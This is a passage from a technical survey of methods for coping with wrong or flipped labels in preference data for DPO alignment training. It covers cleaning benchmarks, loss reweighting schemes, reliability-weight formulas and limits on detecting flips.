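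### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on datasets with no added flips. They cleaned each dataset, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. Some methods found suspect labels with GPT-4o, with reward models trained on the same dataset, or by a vote among six public reward models. Others used IFD, the score that compares the loss on a response with and without its instruction, or selected prompts by their content.

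A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Suspect pairs | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Flipped | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
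| Lowest reward margins | Removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest reward margins | Flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six models disagree | Removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six models disagree | Flipped | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree | Removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six disagree | Flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Lowest IFD differences | Removed | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
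| Lowest IFD differences | Flipped | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs where most of the six models disagreed with the label gave the highest score on all four datasets. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 cases. Removal improved on the uncleaned data in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in 3.

Yeh and Li offer a plausible explanation for why flipping the labels doesn't help. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from. In this experiment, flipping also made the formerly rejected response a target for instruction tuning, which may have added to the harm.

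Label quality alone does not easily explain the PKU-SafeRLHF results. Removing the pairs whose labels disagreed with all six models lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27. The majority vote removed all of those pairs and others, but raised the score to 8.48. Such large swings suggest that the results vary a lot between training runs.

The improvement may also have little to do with finding wrong labels. One of the 13 methods kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without using the responses or labels. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's responses at least as good as those of the model trained on uncleaned data for 76% of HH-RLHF prompts and 78% of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the best results on those datasets. None of the methods removed pairs at random, so the benchmark doesn't show how much improvement would come from training on less data. It also had no verified labels for counting the errors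 each method caught.

Removing comparisons by majority vote also worked well with other training methods, raising the average score in 26 of 28 tests with seven alternatives to DPO, including robust DPO. Results were less consistent with four other base models. The score rose for all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only two on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2. The method therefore seems most useful for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

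### Reducing a comparison's influence during training

Cleaning makes a single decision about each pair, but a training method can revise its weight as the model changes. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaces the average loss over a batch of $B$ pairs with

$$-\beta'\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\right)$$

Compared with plain DPO, this multiplies each pair's influence by an amount proportional to $\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}$. If $\beta' = 1$, the multiplier for a pair with a margin of −3 is one-twentieth of that for a pair with a margin of 3. A larger $\beta'$ makes the multipliers more equal.

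ROPO combines repeated filtering with a loss that allows for noise. It can discard a pair but never reverses one. RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is correct, using a calculation like the one above, and weights the pair accordingly. If all labels have the same reliability and the method updates this probability at every step, each pair has the same influence as under the unbiased loss. *RE-PO* proves that the method recovers annotators' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but a model that has learned a systematic error from its data isn't perfectly calibrated.

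After the first 30% of training, the method in *CompassDPO* mixes in the reversed loss for a few pairs with the most negative margins in each batch. It also partly caps the highest losses in the batch, whether or not the labels look wrong. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, without added label flips, it raised the win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.2% with plain DPO to 59.9%. With 30% of labels flipped, the method reached 55.1%. Capping alone helped more than mixing alone, which suggests that much of the gain came from capping, which does not reverse labels.

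*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) assigns each pair weights for being correct, flipped or tied. The loss reinforces the label, reverses it or pulls the margin toward zero in proportion to those weights. The paper compares this method with earlier ones on UltraFeedback, again without added flips. The table gives percentage win rates against plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch of training.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
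|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 44.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 47.1 | 47.5 | 47.3 |
| RE-PO | 51.6 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
| ROPO | 52.6 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 57.7 | 61.2 | 61.4 |

ROPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO for all three models, while Dr. DPO did slightly worse than DPO each time. The gains were smaller when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the largest model's responses (56.5% for ROPO and 56.8% for PLC-DPO). *RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral and Llama 3, but Cho and colleagues found no consistent benefit from that method.

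Results on natural noise also depend on the dataset. Dr. DPO barely changed the win rate on UltraFeedback in the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, but it raised Pythia's win rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 44.2% to 57.4% in the *CompassDPO* experiments.

### Calculating a reliability weight

Reliability-weighted DPO gives each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, the method assumes that the recorded label appears with probability

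$$wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence and 0 reverses its label. A penalty for low weights keeps most pairs at exactly 1.

To decide which weights to lower, the method divides each margin by a measure of how much margins vary across the data. Let $z$ be the result, which is negative if the model contradicts the label. The weight stays at 1 unless $z$ is below a cutoff, $-c$. For pairs below the cutoff, the formula that Luo and colleagues give for the first update simplifies to

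$$w = \frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-|z|}}$$

They used $c = 0.85$ for their language model. For $z = -3$, this gives $w = 0.573/0.950 = 0.60$. The table shows the effect on a pair's influence, assuming the margins vary by 1, so that $z$ equals the margin.

| Margin according to the label | Weight $w$ | Influence in plain DPO | Influence after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
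| −2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| −3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A weight of 0.60 is enough to remove 98% of the influence of the most contradicted pair. Repeated updates lower that weight to 0.57. With the settings used for the language model, the weight can never fall below 0.54, so the method doesn't reverse any labels, though it almost ignores the most contradicted ones.

### Why single labels cannot reveal every flip

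If 90% of raters prefer response A, a single label for B may be a mistake or a real minority preference. We can't tell which from the label, even if the model estimates the 90% figure exactly.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a limit on detection. Suppose the true margin $d$ is known, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one. The best possible test then misclassifies a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a dataset of 19,852 comparisons, the size they used, the expected number of mistakes is:

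| True margin of every pair | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 942 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.1 |

Classifying all $n$ labels correctly requires margins slightly larger than $\log n$, which is 9.9 here. At a margin of 10, people would prefer the same response more than 99.99% of the time, which is unrealistic for most pairs. Collecting more pairs makes perfect detection harder, because each new pair is another chance to make a mistake. If a fixed share of the pairs have moderate margins, the probability of finding every flip without a false alarm approaches zero as the dataset grows. Asking several people to label the same pair avoids this limit if their mistakes are independent.

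The limit applies to finding every flip, but a method can still catch the obvious ones. In one simulation, only pairs with margins of at least 3.5 had flipped labels. These flips resemble a rater clicking the wrong button on an easy pair. Reliability-weighted DPO flagged 95% of them and 0.8% of the correct labels.

### Beating DPO trained on clean labels

Luo and colleagues also report that their method, trained on flipped labels, beats plain DPO trained on clean ones. The table shows their UltraFeedback results for DPO alongside those for the other methods. The scores are again win rates against a model trained with DPO for two epochs without added flips, so 50% means as good as that model.

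| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The "clean" labels come from GPT-4's scores and contain errors, so reliability weighting may help by reducing the influence of those errors. It may also improve training for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, as a regularizer does.

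PLC-DPO's results favour the second explanation. It did as well as reliability-weighted DPO, yet it corrected flipped pairs no more than chance would. With 20% of labels flipped, for example, 20% of its total correction went to flipped pairs. This may be partly because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin when it standardizes margins. If the average is 2, a pair with a margin of 0.5 looks suspicious even though the model ranks the two responses in the labelled order.

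Reliability-weighted DPO applied a larger share of its total correction to flipped pairs, 43% at the same flip rate. It left about 70% of flips unflagged, yet its win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose. Its accuracy on held-out labels fell from 65.1% without added flips to 61.2% with 30%, below plain DPO's 65.3% at that flip rate. Its higher win rate therefore doesn't come from predicting the labels better.

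Reliability-weighted DPO may have outperformed plain DPO simply because the plain DPO model needed more training. Without added flips, one epoch of DPO scored 37.8% against two epochs of DPO, while one epoch of reliability-weighted DPO scored 48.8%. This 11-point advantage shrank to about 3 points after two epochs. Contradicted pairs keep the model's margins small, so reducing their influence lets the model move further from the reference model in the same number of steps. Robust DPO, which strengthens the push toward every label, also beat plain DPO on the flipped data, while conservative DPO, which weakens that push, did worse.

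A longer DPO run would test this explanation, as would reducing the weights of the same number of randomly chosen pairs. In the simulations, where the original labels really had no flips, reliability-weighted DPO had a slightly larger error (0.178) than plain DPO (0.162). This fits the idea that the method needs wrong labels to gain an advantage, but the simulated models were also trained to completion, which left less room for a general improvement. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence that the method corrects natural labeling errors.

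### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of the experiments with known errors flip labels at random, so the correct preference remains the most common one among similar pairs. Luo and colleagues also simulated a systematic error by concentrating flips on pairs with a particular irrelevant feature. They measured the angle between the preference direction each method learned and the true one. For a model trained on correct labels, the angle was 8.8 degrees.

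| Flip rate | DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.6° |

Reliability weighting removed about 28% of the extra error at a 10% flip rate, 4% at 30% and none at 40%. The other methods tested did no better on average. The theory also requires the first DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues note that even a minority of systematic flips can turn that first fit toward the wrong preference, and that their method then stays close to that fit.

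*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a method for modeling errors that depend on content. The method uses the same likelihood as the unbiased loss, but gives each pair its own flip rate, $\varepsilon_i$. A logistic regression predicts this rate from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. After some initial ordinary training, the method alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. If the model contradicts a label with a margin of −3, the pair's influence is 0.44 at an estimated flip rate of 5% and 0.02 at 40%. Above 50%, the method trains the model toward the opposite label.

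The regression can capture that raters make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. It can't fully describe a rater who always chooses the longer response, because its features include the average length and the size of the length difference, but not which response is longer. It must therefore give a pair the same flip rate whether the label favours the long response or the short one, even though all of this rater's wrong labels favour the long one.

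Even a method that used the direction of the difference would need evidence from outside this rater's labels, such as a sample of pairs checked by experts, to determine whether longer responses are better.
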